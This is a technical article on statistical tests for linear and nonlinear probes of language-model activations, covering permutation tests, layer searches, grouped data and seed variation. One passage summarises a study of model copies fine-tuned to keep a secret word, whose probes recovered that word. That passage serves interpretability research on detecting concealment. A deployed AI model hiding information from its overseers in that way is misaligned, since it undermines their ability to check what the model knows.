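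This correction doesn't help a probe that gives the same answer every time. In the first section's example, 90% of the statements were true, and the probability of "yes" varied between 85% and 95% depending on the activation. Suppose these two values are equally common. A probe that answers "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 50% always answers "yes". If the researcher moves the threshold to 90%, the probe is right for 53% of the true statements and 75% of the false ones, an average of 64%. Whenever activations and concept are dependent, the ideal probe with its threshold at the concept's overall frequency averages more than 50%.

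### A probe as a two-sample test

Statisticians call the direct probe test a classifier two-sample test. Here, the two samples are the activations of true statements and those of false ones. Truth is independent of the activations exactly when both samples come from the same distribution, so the direct probe test for a yes/no concept is already a test of independence.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the method can also compare true pairs with shuffled pairs, which is the idea behind the CPC test, but that specialized independence tests may be more powerful for that purpose. In their experiments they mostly compared two samples directly, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. With 201 test examples, it distinguished positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of repetitions, about as often as the best of the established tests.

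Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, the power of a test based on its accuracy approaches 1 as the data grow if the average of its two class accuracies stays above ½ by a fixed margin. They also show that when the two samples are normal distributions with different means, testing the held-out accuracy of a standard linear classifier has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or 0.56, compared with a test designed to detect a difference in means. The accuracy test therefore needs about 77% more data to reach the same power.

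Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, are more critical. Their simulations imitate brain imaging, where samples are small. In the basic simulation, each data set had 40 observations of 23 coordinates, and the average of every coordinate differed slightly between the two classes. Tests that compared the classes directly were more powerful than tests of classification accuracy. The results were similar with 400 observations of 230 coordinates.

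One cause they examine is that accuracy comes in steps. With 20 test examples, for instance, 14 or more right answers happen by luck 5.8% of the time, so the threshold for a test at the 0.05 level must be 15. This lowers the false rejection rate to 2.1%, which also reduces the test's power. With 1,000 test examples, the steps are too small to matter.

These results don't carry over directly to a language model's activations. In the basic simulation, every coordinate has a different average in the two classes. In the product example no coordinate does, so a test for a difference in means would find no difference. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues recommend a tailored test when data are scarce and the researcher knows what difference to expect, and a flexible classifier when data are abundant and the difference is hard to specify. Activations usually fit the second case, because researchers can easily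 run more statements through a model, as long as someone can label them.

### A good probe already supplies the ideal score

The ideal score for the CPC test ranks pairs by the likelihood ratio L, which simplifies for a concept with a few possible values. Since P(a, c) = P(c | a) × P(a),

L(a, c) = P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c)) = P(c | a) / P(c).

The numerator is the probability that a probe estimates, and the denominator is the concept value's overall frequency. In the made-up table with one coordinate, the statement is true with probability 0.7 when the coordinate is positive, so L is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, as before.

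A researcher can therefore run the CPC test with a nonlinear probe instead of a classifier trained on pairs. The researcher trains the probe on the first half of the data, then scores each pair in the second half by dividing the probability the probe gives to the pair's label by that label's frequency. The p-value remains valid under the same conditions as before. Training may also be easier, because the probe is trained to predict the label directly, while a classifier of pairs has to learn from examples that the label matters only in combination with the activation.

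In a direct test, too, the likelihood ratio of the two samples equals the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) shows. The paper's test uses the classifier's probabilities and so approximates the likelihood-ratio test, while a test of accuracy reduces each probability to a yes or a no.

### What the shifted pairs cost

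To compare how well the two tests use the same probe, suppose the concept is balanced and the probe answers only "yes" or "no", and is right with probability a for either label. For the CPC test, let a pair score 1 if the probe's answer matches the pair's label and 0 if it doesn't.

A true pair scores 1 with probability a. A shifted pair has another statement's label, so it scores 1 with probability ½. The true pair has the lower score with probability (1 − a)/2. The two scores tie with probability ½, and the random numbers that break ties put the true pair lower in half of these cases. The expected value of R, the share of comparisons in which the true pair ranks lower, is therefore

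(1 − a)/2 + ¼ = ¾ − a/2,

which is (a − ½)/2 below ½. The correction sums in the variance are zero on average here, because labels are balanced and the probe gives both answers equally often. The standard deviation of R is thus √(1/(6n)), and the size of z is about

(a − ½)/2 × √(6n) = 1.22(a − ½)√n.

For the direct test, z is 2(a − ½)√n, where a is the probe's accuracy and n is the number of test statements. The CPC test's formula has about 1.22 in place of the 2. With an accuracy of 55% and 1,000 test statements, z is 3.16 for the direct test and 1.94 for the CPC test, which gives them about a 94% and a 61% chance of rejecting at the 0.05 level. To reach the same z, the CPC test needs (2/1.22)² ≈ 8/3 times as many test statements, or about 2,670 instead of 1,000.

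The test needs more statements mostly because it estimates chance accuracy, which the researcher already knows is ½. If each tie counted as half instead of being broken at random, ½ − R would be half the difference between the probe's accuracy, which is the share of true pairs that match, and the share of shifted pairs that match. The second share estimates chance accuracy, and its noise doubles the variance, so the test needs twice as many statements. Breaking ties at random raises the requirement by another third, which makes it 2 × 4/3 = 8/3 times as many.

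The doubling comes from using a single shift. The share of matches averaged over every possible shuffle depends only on how many labels and how many predictions are yes, so it has almost no noise. Shuffling the frozen scores many times, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids the doubling.

Graded scores improve both tests. Suppose the probe reports correct probabilities, and across statements these follow a narrow normal distribution centered on ½. Answering "yes" when the probability is above ½ still gives an accuracy of a. The direct test can then use the probe's AUC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one.

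| Test | z | z for a = 0.55, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC, tested directly | 2.45(a − ½)√n | 3.87 |
| Probe's accuracy, tested directly | 2(a − ½)√n | 3.16 |
| CPC test, graded scores | 1.73(a − ½)√n | 2.74 |
| CPC test, yes/no answers, ties count half | 1.41(a − ½)√n | 2.24 |
| CPC test, yes/no answers, random tie-breaking | 1.22(a − ½)√n | 1.94 |

With graded scores the CPC test needs twice as many statements as the direct AUC test, and a third more than plain accuracy.

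The CPC test can beat the accuracy test if the probe is much more confident about some statements than others. Suppose it classifies 10% of the statements confidently and correctly, and gives the rest tied scores that are no better than guessing. Its accuracy is again 55% and the accuracy test's z is again 3.16. The CPC test with graded scores gets about 3.7, even though it breaks the ties among the other 90% at random. But a direct test that counts only the confident predictions would find 100 right answers out of 100, for a z of 10. Whenever a probe outputs probabilities, it's worth testing those as well as the accuracy.

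### Concepts that are not yes or no

A direct test can also handle a numerical concept. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fits a penalized linear regression that predicts a continuous state-of-mind score from a text's representation. The test statistic is R² (unrelated to the R of the CPC test), the share of the score's variance that the regression explains on held-out texts. For all five representations, R² was higher with the real scores than with any of 200 shuffles of them, so every p-value was 1/201.

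However, R² only detects information about a concept's average value. Suppose the concept is a rating from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive), and the activations encode how strong the feeling is but not whether it is positive or negative. The activations then narrow down the rating, since a strong feeling means a rating near −5 or +5. But the average rating is zero for every activation, so even a perfect nonlinear regression would have an R² of zero. A researcher who suspected this could predict the square of the rating instead, but a classifier trained on true and shifted pairs could learn the pattern without the researcher having to suspect it first.

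The case for classifying pairs is stronger when the concept is a long vector or a text, such as an annotator's explanation of each statement. To use the formula P(c | a)/P(c), a researcher would need a model that assigns probabilities to whole explanations. Training a separate probe for every feature of the explanations would take many tests and could still miss dependence that appears only in combinations of features. A classifier of pairs only has to predict whether a given explanation goes with a given activation. The blood-cell data also paired two long vectors.

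A single shift may also be worth its drawbacks here. Shuffling frozen scores takes almost no computation for a yes/no concept, but 1,000 different texts give a million possible pairs of text and activation, and hundreds of shuffles would use a large part of them. If the classifier is a large model that has to read each text together with each activation, scoring only 2,000 pairs saves considerable computation.

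### Tests based on distances and kernels

Distance correlation and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) need no classifier. They check whether statements with similar activations also have similar concept values. To compute the statistic behind distance correlation, a researcher does the following:

1. Calculate the distance between the activations of every two statements, and put the results in an n × n table.
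2. Make a second table with the distances between their concept values. For a yes/no concept, these are 0 or 1.
3. In each table, subtract the row average and the column average from every entry, and add back the overall average.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, and average the products.

If the activations and the concept are independent, the result should be close to zero, and shuffling the concept values shows how far from zero it can get by chance. HSIC does the same with similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel defines the similarity, and a common choice gives values near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones. With a suitable kernel and enough data, HSIC can in principle detect any kind of dependence.

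These tests need no training, so they can use the whole sample, but every coordinate contributes to the distances, whether or not it is related to the concept. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the others are standard normal noise. The informative coordinate adds 4 to the squared distance between a true and a false statement, while the noise adds about 8,190, with a standard deviation of about 180. This is why distance correlation lost power in the simulations by Cai and colleagues as they added noise coordinates, and why it can be worthwhile to use half of the data to train a classifier that ignores the noise.

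If the information is spread over all the coordinates, distance-based tests work much better. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' basic simulation, where every coordinate's average shifted, a distance-based test and a kernel-based test were among the direct comparisons that beat classification accuracy. Which kind of test is more powerful thus depends on how the network encodes the concept, which the researcher generally doesn't know beforehand.

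Computing time is rarely a reason to choose between them. The table gives Cai and colleagues' timings for data in which each of the two variables has 100 coordinates.

| Observations | CPC test | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 2,000 | 2.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 3,000 | 3.3 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| 4,000 | 5.2 seconds | 9.0 seconds |

The break-even point is just under 2,000 observations, the size of the running example. It would be higher for longer vectors, which slow the CPC test more than they slow distance correlation. Cai and colleagues did not time HSIC.

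### Tests by betting

All of these tests fix the number of statements in advance. A researcher who looks at the p-value after every 100 statements and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will falsely reject far more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests allow this kind of monitoring. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use one to find which concepts an image classifier's predictions depend on.

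The test is a game in which an imaginary gambler bets against independence, starting with a wealth of 1. Each round has a payoff κ between −1 and 1, and the gambler stakes a fraction v of the current wealth, which changes to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + vκ).

If the null hypothesis is true, the payoff in each round averages zero regardless of earlier rounds, so the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At a significance level of 0.05, the researcher can check the wealth after every round and reject independence the first time it reaches 20.

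Teneggi and Sulam get a fair payoff by taking two new observations per round and swapping their concept values. A function ρ, based on HSIC and estimated only from earlier rounds, scores the two true pairs and the two swapped pairs. The payoff is positive if the true pairs have the higher total score. Each observation is used first for testing and then to improve ρ for later rounds, so none is used only for training.

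The same game works with a probe. For a balanced concept, let the payoff be +1 when the probe predicts the next label correctly and −1 when it doesn't. A gambler who always stakes 10% of their wealth multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 each time. If the probe is right 55% of the time, the wealth grows by about 0.5% per statement and reaches 20 after roughly 600 statements. An ordinary accuracy test needs about 620 statements to have an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. This comparison somewhat favors betting, because 10% is the best stake for exactly this accuracy, and a real gambler would have to learn it while betting.

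In Teneggi and Sulam's simulations, the test kept its false positive rate within the chosen significance level and stopped sooner when the dependence was stronger. They use the stopping times to rank concepts by importance. The choice of kernel also mattered, because a variant that tests conditional independence failed to reject at any strength of dependence when it used a linear kernel. Their tests relate a model's output to the strength of a concept in its internal representation, so they don't show how well betting works for testing dependence between activations and human labels.

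Their test's computing time grows with the square of the number of observations. Stopping early saves the most when labels are expensive, for example when experts have to check whether each statement is true. A researcher who already has 2,000 labeled statements gains little from stopping early.

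## What must be shuffled for the p-value to be valid?

Whenever researchers shuffle labels, they must repeat every step that used those labels. If the probe learned from other statements, the held-out labels affected only the final score, so only that needs recomputing. If the same labels also helped to train the probe, tune it or choose the layer, they must redo those steps after every shuffle. The labels must also be exchangeable, and they often aren't when many examples come from one sentence or one prompt template.

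### Shuffling the test labels or rerunning everything

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,600 of the 2,000 true and false statements and tests it on the other 400. There are two ways to get reference accuracies:

- **Test-label shuffle:** keep the trained probe and its 400 predictions, shuffle the 400 held-out labels, and count the matches again.
- **Full rerun:** shuffle all 2,000 labels, train a new probe on 1,600 statements, and test it on the other 400.

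The test-label shuffle is valid for any probe, and the proof is short:

1. The probe learned nothing from the 400 held-out labels, so its 400 predictions are fixed before these labels come into play.
2. If activations and concept are independent, every order of the held-out labels is equally likely. The real accuracy and the B shuffled accuracies are then exchangeable, so the real one is no more likely than any other to be near the top.
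3. As before, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where b is the number of shuffles whose accuracy is at least as high as the real one. For it to be at most 0.05, the real accuracy must be among the top 5% of the 1 + B values. By step 2, this happens with a probability of at most 5%.

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a test that uses generative neural networks to compare two datasets. The frozen networks score each held-out observation without information about which dataset it came from, and each shuffle only reassigns the scores to the two datasets. As in the CPC test, poor training reduces the test's power but does not invalidate the p-value.

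An early version of the paper by Kim and colleagues nevertheless recommends the full rerun. It argues that shuffling the test labels checks whether one particular classifier beats chance, while the full rerun checks whether any classifier can be learned that does. It calls the difference subtle but doesn't analyze it formally. The distinction matters little for a test of independence. If activations and concept are independent, no probe has a true accuracy above chance, so good evidence that one probe does is enough to reject independence.

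*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) describes a similar choice for tests that use one part of the data to set weights and another to compute the statistic. Shuffling the labels in all parts and shuffling them only in the part used for the statistic are both valid for samples of any size. The partial shuffle takes less computation, because the weights stay the same, and its power is easier to analyze.

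The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the next is 2/21, or 0.095. A test at the 0.05 level therefore rejects only if the real accuracy beats all 20 shuffled ones. The test is still valid, but it has less power than it would with more shuffles. Suppose 3% of all possible shuffles would match or beat the real accuracy. The real accuracy would then beat all 20 random shuffles with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so the test would miss the dependence 46% of the time. With 999 shuffles, it would almost always reject.

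### Cross-validation and tuning

A researcher with few labeled examples can rarely spare many for testing. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. In the five-fold version, the researcher splits the data into five parts and, for each part, trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that part. Because each label helps train four probes and score the fifth, the first step of the proof fails.

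As an extreme example of the damage, suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 statements are true, and that one coordinate of the activation is positive for 1,000 statements and negative for the rest, independently of which are true. The probe uses only this sign and predicts the more common label among the training statements that share it. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains 2,000 such probes, each on all the statements but one.

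If, by chance, 510 of the statements with a positive coordinate are true, the probes predict "yes" for a positive coordinate and "no" for a negative one, and are right 51% of the time. If only 490 are true, the probes predict the opposite and are again right 51% of the time. Accuracy is therefore above 50% whether more or fewer than 500 are true. In the rare case that exactly 500 are true, every prediction is wrong.

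If the researcher keeps these predictions and shuffles only the labels, the shuffled accuracies fall on both sides of 50%. The real accuracy lands in their top 5% about 10% of the time, which is twice the intended false-rejection rate. Rerunning the cross-validation after each shuffle fixes this, because the probes are then fitted to the shuffled labels just as they were to the real ones.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* uses this full rerun for its probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. The examples are prompts to the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. The probe uses the activation just before the response to predict whether the model will ask one. Five-fold cross-validation measures the accuracy, and a second cross-validation inside the training folds sets the penalty on large weights. The study repeats both procedures on 200 random shuffles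 of the labels for each layer. From layer 16 onward, the accuracy with the real labels was higher than with any of the 200 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

Tuning doesn't always require a full rerun. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* compares seven sizes of neural network, with ten random starts each, on a separate validation set of 1,000 brain recordings. Since the choice of size used no test labels, the study could keep its classifier fixed and shuffle the test labels alone. It did, however, use test accuracy to break a tie among four random starts equally close to the median validation accuracy, choosing the one whose test accuracy was closest to the median. This can't explain the result, because any accuracy of 12.3% or more would have been significant at the 0.01 level, and the classifier reached 22.6%.

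### Searching over layers

Suppose the researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers, tests all of them on the same 400 statements, and reports the best one. If the activations are independent of the concept, each accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a single probe exceeds 54.1% accuracy 5% of the time. If the 32 accuracies were also independent of each other, at least one would exceed 54.1% in 81% of studies.

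The remedy is to include the search in the shuffle, using what statisticians call the maximum statistic:

1. Shuffle the 400 held-out labels once.
2. Compute the accuracy of all 32 frozen probes on these shuffled labels, and record only the highest.
3. Repeat both steps 999 times.
4. For each layer, let b be the number of recorded maxima that are at least as high as that layer's real accuracy, and compute (1 + b)/(1 + B).

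If the concept is independent of the activations at all 32 layers taken together, this procedure keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection, at or below 5%. The probes can stay frozen because the held-out labels were used only to score them and pick the best. With cross-validation, the researcher would have to retrain all 32 probes after each shuffle. The method also works for searches over concepts or positions, as long as each shuffle reorders the statements in the same way for every test.

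The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, also controls the family-wise error rate, but it doesn't account for the similarity between layers. If the 32 accuracies were independent, a layer would need an accuracy of about 57.4% to be significant. If all layers gave identical predictions, 54.1% would be enough. Real layers are somewhere in between. Because each shuffle gives the same labels to all layers, the threshold set by the shuffled maxima accounts for how similar the layers are.

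Bonferroni also requires more shuffles. With 32 layers, a p-value must be at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, to be significant, which takes at least 639 shuffles. The maximum statistic can reach significance at the 0.05 level with 19 shuffles.

### Four designs from 2026

Recent studies use shuffled labels in quite different ways. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trains linear probes to predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The table compares its design with three others.

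| Study | Labels shuffled | Steps repeated | Error rate controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | All 100 | Tuning, training and testing | False rejections at each layer separately |
| *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* | 1,000 test labels | Scoring | False rejections for one trained classifier |
| Mishra and colleagues | Training labels | Training and testing | None, because there is no rule for rejecting |
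| *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* | Training labels | Training and testing | No known rate |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* tests 20 layers separately, so at the 0.05 level we would expect one false rejection even if no layer carried the information. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.0025, but the smallest that 200 shuffles can give is about 0.005. A test of the maximum statistic across layers could have reached significance with 200 shuffles, if the study had used the same ones at every layer. Correcting for the number of layers probably wouldn't change the conclusion, since balanced accuracy peaks at 0.87, where chance is 0.5.

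Mishra and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.488 for probes trained on shuffled labels and AUCs between 0.73 and 0.80 for their real probes, depending on the language model. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over layers and the second comes from the layer with the best test score. But choosing the best layer can't explain an AUC of 0.73. With 200 test examples, the AUC under independence has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 16 independent layers would average about 0.57. Mishra and colleagues also take the shuffled-label result as confirmation that the real probes detect correctness, but shuffling would bring the AUC down to about 0.5 even if those probes had only picked up a stylistic quirk of the wrong answers.

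*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* runs each setup 100 times. When the training and test sentences come from the same dataset, each run uses a new random split of 1,600 training and 400 test sentences. The study also trains a second set of probes on shuffled labels. It compares the two sets of accuracies with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ, and corrects for multiple tests. It also requires a gap of at least 5 percentage points.

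The t-test treats the 100 runs as independent, but any two of them share 1,280 of their 1,600 training sentences on average. More runs shrink the t-test's standard error without adding any sentences. Suppose grammaticality is independent of the activations, and this sample of 2,000 sentences happens to give an average accuracy of 51%. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs, 100 runs of each kind give a t of 2.8 and 1,000 runs of each kind give a t of 8.9. The test shows that average accuracy on these sentences is above 50%, which is weak evidence about other sentences.

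The required gap of 5 points is the main safeguard against false positives. It was set after the gaps for activations from just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, where there is nothing to detect yet, were found to range from −2.6 to 1.7 points. With 2,000 sentences, 5 points is a cautious threshold, since luck moves the average accuracy by only about 1 point. But the smallest dataset has only 190 sentences. If a fixed probe is tested on all of them, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.6 points and will exceed chance by 5 points or more through luck alone about 8% of the time.

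The researcher could get a proper p-value by shuffling the labels of all 2,000 sentences, carrying out the 100 runs, recording the average accuracy, and repeating this whole procedure 999 times. That means training about 100,000 probes, but each takes little compute because its weights are just the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

### Tokens, templates and checkpoints

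The proofs so far assume that the examples are independent draws from a population. Language-model datasets often break this assumption. For example, a researcher may collect an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence, fill one template with many names, or use many activations from each of a few checkpoints (saved versions of a model).

Suppose the test set contains 2,000 tokens from 100 sentences, 20 from each, and every token has its sentence's label, such as positive or negative sentiment. If the probe is right about one token, it will probably be right about the others in that sentence. Let ρ be the correlation between being right on two tokens of the same sentence, m the number of tokens per sentence, and n the total number of tokens. At chance accuracy, the standard deviation of the accuracy is

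√( ¼ × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / n ).

With ρ = 0.5, the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is 10.5, so the 2,000 tokens carry as much information as 2,000/10.5, or about 190, independent examples. The standard deviation of the accuracy is 0.036, while the formula for independent examples gives 0.011. The binomial test would reject the null hypothesis at accuracies above 51.8%, which a probe with no real ability would exceed 31% of the time.

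Shuffling the labels of individual tokens leads to the same mistake. It creates sentences in which about half the tokens are positive and half negative, which never happens in the real data. The shuffled accuracies then cluster too tightly around 50%, so the real accuracy looks more unusual than it is.

Splitting the data by token is worse still. About 16 tokens of each sentence might go into the training set and the other 4 into the test set. Tokens of one sentence often have similar activations, so a probe can learn to recognize each of the 100 sentences and remember its label. With 4,096 coordinates, even a linear probe may do this. Its held-out accuracy could approach 100% even if the researcher had assigned the labels to sentences by tossing a coin. The test would then reject independence almost every time, although nothing the probe learned would help it label a new sentence.

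The same can happen with checkpoints. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, made 20 fine-tuned copies of a language model. Each copy learned to keep one of five words secret, with four copies per word. Linear probes identified the secret word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. But activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test folds, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva warn, the result doesn't show that the probes would work on a new copy. A probe could have learned to recognize each of the 20 copies without finding anything common to the four copies that share a word. A better test would train the probe on three copies per word and test it on the fourth.

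Dependence between activations does not invalidate the p-value if the labels were assigned at random. The brain recordings in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* all come from one person, and slow changes in the body make neighboring recordings alike, but the digits that the person imagined came in pseudorandom order. If the recordings contained no information about the digits, any other order would have been about as likely, so shuffling the test labels remains reasonable. The study also keeps each session's blocks of 1,000 recordings whole when it splits the data, so that a test recording has no close neighbors in the training set.

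### Shuffling and splitting by group

If examples come in groups, the researcher should keep each group entirely in either the training set or the test set and shuffle the labels of whole groups. For the 100 sentences, the researcher would train the probe on other sentences, shuffle the 100 sentence labels, and give every token its sentence's new label. The shuffled data then have the same structure as the real data, so the spread of the shuffled accuracies reflects the correlation within sentences, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ.

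Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, apply this to prompts about causal reasoning. Each prompt presents evidence and a causal question. One of four labels marks whether the evidence favors the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question. The training set has 144 prompts based on 18 scenarios, and the test set has 98 prompts based on 49 other studies. A linear probe predicts the label from the activation at the last token in the second-to-last layer.

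For each of 1,000 shuffles, Kong and Li draw one remapping of the four labels per scenario and apply it to all of that scenario's prompts. For example, every "favors" in a scenario might become "challenges", so prompts that shared a label still share one. They then retrain the probe and test it on the test set, whose labels they leave unchanged. Balanced accuracy was about 0.66 for all three language models they studied, with a p-value of 0.001 for each.

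Random remapping makes the four labels equally common on average. They may not be equally common in the real training set, so the shuffled data may not match the real data exactly. Balanced accuracy limits the effect of this mismatch because the test set contains only three of the four labels, and under independence the expected balanced accuracy can't exceed one third, however often the probe gives each answer.

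Mishra and colleagues also keep the correct and incorrect answers to each question on the same side of their data split. They resample whole questions to compute confidence intervals, and note that treating the two answers as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

The drawback of shuffling by group is that only groups count as independent examples. If the prompts come from six templates, three that produce true statements and three that produce false ones, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels to the templates. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/20, however many prompts each template generates.

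If labels vary within groups, a researcher can also shuffle them only within each group. This tests a different hypothesis, that activations and concept are independent within each group. Similarly, shuffles that preserve the concept's dependence on the model's output test whether activations and concept are independent given that output.

### Why the cyclic shift needs randomly ordered data

The CPC test's single shift works only if the next statement's label is effectively random. Datasets often list all the true statements first and then all the false ones. Cai and colleagues split the data into the first rows and the remaining rows. If the researcher split the sorted file of 2,000 statements this way, the first half would contain only true statements. Shifting the labels within that half would leave every pair unchanged, so the classifier would have nothing to learn.

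Splitting the file at random but leaving each half in its original order helps very little. Each half then has about 500 true statements followed by about 500 false ones. The shift changes a label only where the true statements end and where the last activation gets the first label. The other 998 shifted pairs are identical to the original pairs, so R stays near ½ even if the activations reveal truth perfectly. The estimate of R's variance is also unreliable, because it assumes that few of the pairs are identical, and it can be close to zero or even negative.

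The researcher can fix this by putting the statements in random order once, before splitting them. When tokens share their sentence's label, random ordering would restore the contrast between true and shifted pairs, but the tokens would still be dependent, and the p-value formula assumes independence. To address this, the researcher could use one activation per sentence, or train the classifier on some sentences and shuffle the labels among the others, giving all tokens in a sentence the same label.

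### Control tasks measure memorization

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also use random labels, but they give every occurrence of a word the same label. Their real task is to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they draw a random tag for each distinct word. If "dog" gets the tag for verbs, it is labeled a verb in every training and test sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing words and remembering their tags.

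Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network predicts parts of speech hardly better than the linear probe, but it is much better at memorizing arbitrary tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activations organize words by part of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer scores higher. Linear probes are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

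Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag. The activation identifies the word, so activations and control tags are dependent, and an independence test should reject. High accuracy on the control task is therefore not a false positive, and the task doesn't give a p-value. If Hewitt and Liang had shuffled the tags of individual occurrences, "dog" could have a different tag each time, and memorizing words would not help on the test sentences. The control task measures memorization because the same words appear in training and testing. A probe can similarly memorize sentences if their tokens are on both sides of the split.

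Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the language model GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on the control task was 49% on the trained model and 36% on the random one, and a neural network probe's was 70% and 46%. Control accuracy thus also depends on how easily the activations let a probe identify words, so selectivity does not measure the probe alone.

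A researcher could turn the control task into a test by drawing 999 random assignments of tags to words and counting how many are as easy to predict as the real parts of speech. A small p-value would mean that the activations fit the real tags better than they fit arbitrary word-level tags, which is a stronger claim than dependence.

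## What does the null distribution mean when every probe reads the same network?

The 2,000 activations in the running example all come from one network, and so would the activations for any further probe. This doesn't invalidate a test of whether that network's activations depend on the concept, unless the network learned from the test labels. For a claim about networks in general, however, the activations amount to a sample of one. If the network has a quirk, every activation shares it, and a larger test set only measures the quirk more precisely.

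### Fixed weights and new statements

Write W for the network's weights and f_W(x) for the activation it computes from a statement x. Once training is over, W no longer changes. If the researcher draws labeled statements independently from a population, each pair Aᵢ = f_W(Xᵢ) and Cᵢ depends only on its own draw. Given W, the pairs are therefore independent as well:

P(all n pairs | W) = P(A₁, C₁ | W) × P(A₂, C₂ | W) × … × P(Aₙ, Cₙ | W).

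Under the label null, shuffling the labels does not change this product, just as it did not for the four statements in the first section, so the test keeps its level. This holds for every network in which the null is true, regardless of how its weights were set.

A researcher who weighs 200 people on a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high can still find out whether smokers weigh more than non-smokers, because the error is the same for everyone. The error would matter only if the researcher wanted to know what other scales show.

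Chance features of the test statements can also affect every probe of the same network. If 32 probes, one per layer, all do well on the same 400 statements, that is much weaker evidence than 32 separate confirmations. The same applies to different networks that read the same texts. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* reports the smallest possible p-value for all five representations and interprets this as a sign of "robust geometric organization rather than model-specific effects". The agreement is some evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to one model, but an accidental feature of the texts could have produced all five results.

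### Other training runs

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, so training with another seed gives a different network. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about one trained model, which they call an artifact, from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds so that researchers could test claims about the procedure. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly resamples seeds and test examples, separately and with replacement, and computes the average score over both each time. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the result is. Researchers with only one trained model can't estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from the seed.

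More test statements can't make up for this. Suppose a probe's true accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the researcher uses one run to estimate the average over all runs, the standard error in points is

√(3² + 50²/n),

where n is the number of test statements. With 400 statements, this is 3.9 points. With 40,000 statements it is still 3.0, although the accuracy of the one network is now known to within a quarter of a point. Ten runs with 400 new statements each would bring it down to 1.2.

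One run can refute the claim that the training procedure never produces dependence, but it can't show that the procedure usually does. If R independent runs all show dependence, and each test result is correct, the researcher can be 95% confident that the procedure produces dependence in at least a fraction 0.05^(1/R) of runs. This lower limit is 5% for one run, 37% for three, 74% for ten and 89% for 25.

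How much training runs differ depends on the claim being tested. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. They probed the models for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and the results were largely stable across seeds. However, two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy on other tasks.

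*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) looked for components that attend to the previous token in models from the same family trained with different random seeds. These components appeared at about the same stage of training in every seed, but their positions in the network varied more. A result such as "some layer carries the concept" may therefore be more likely to hold in a new training run than "layer 16 carries it".

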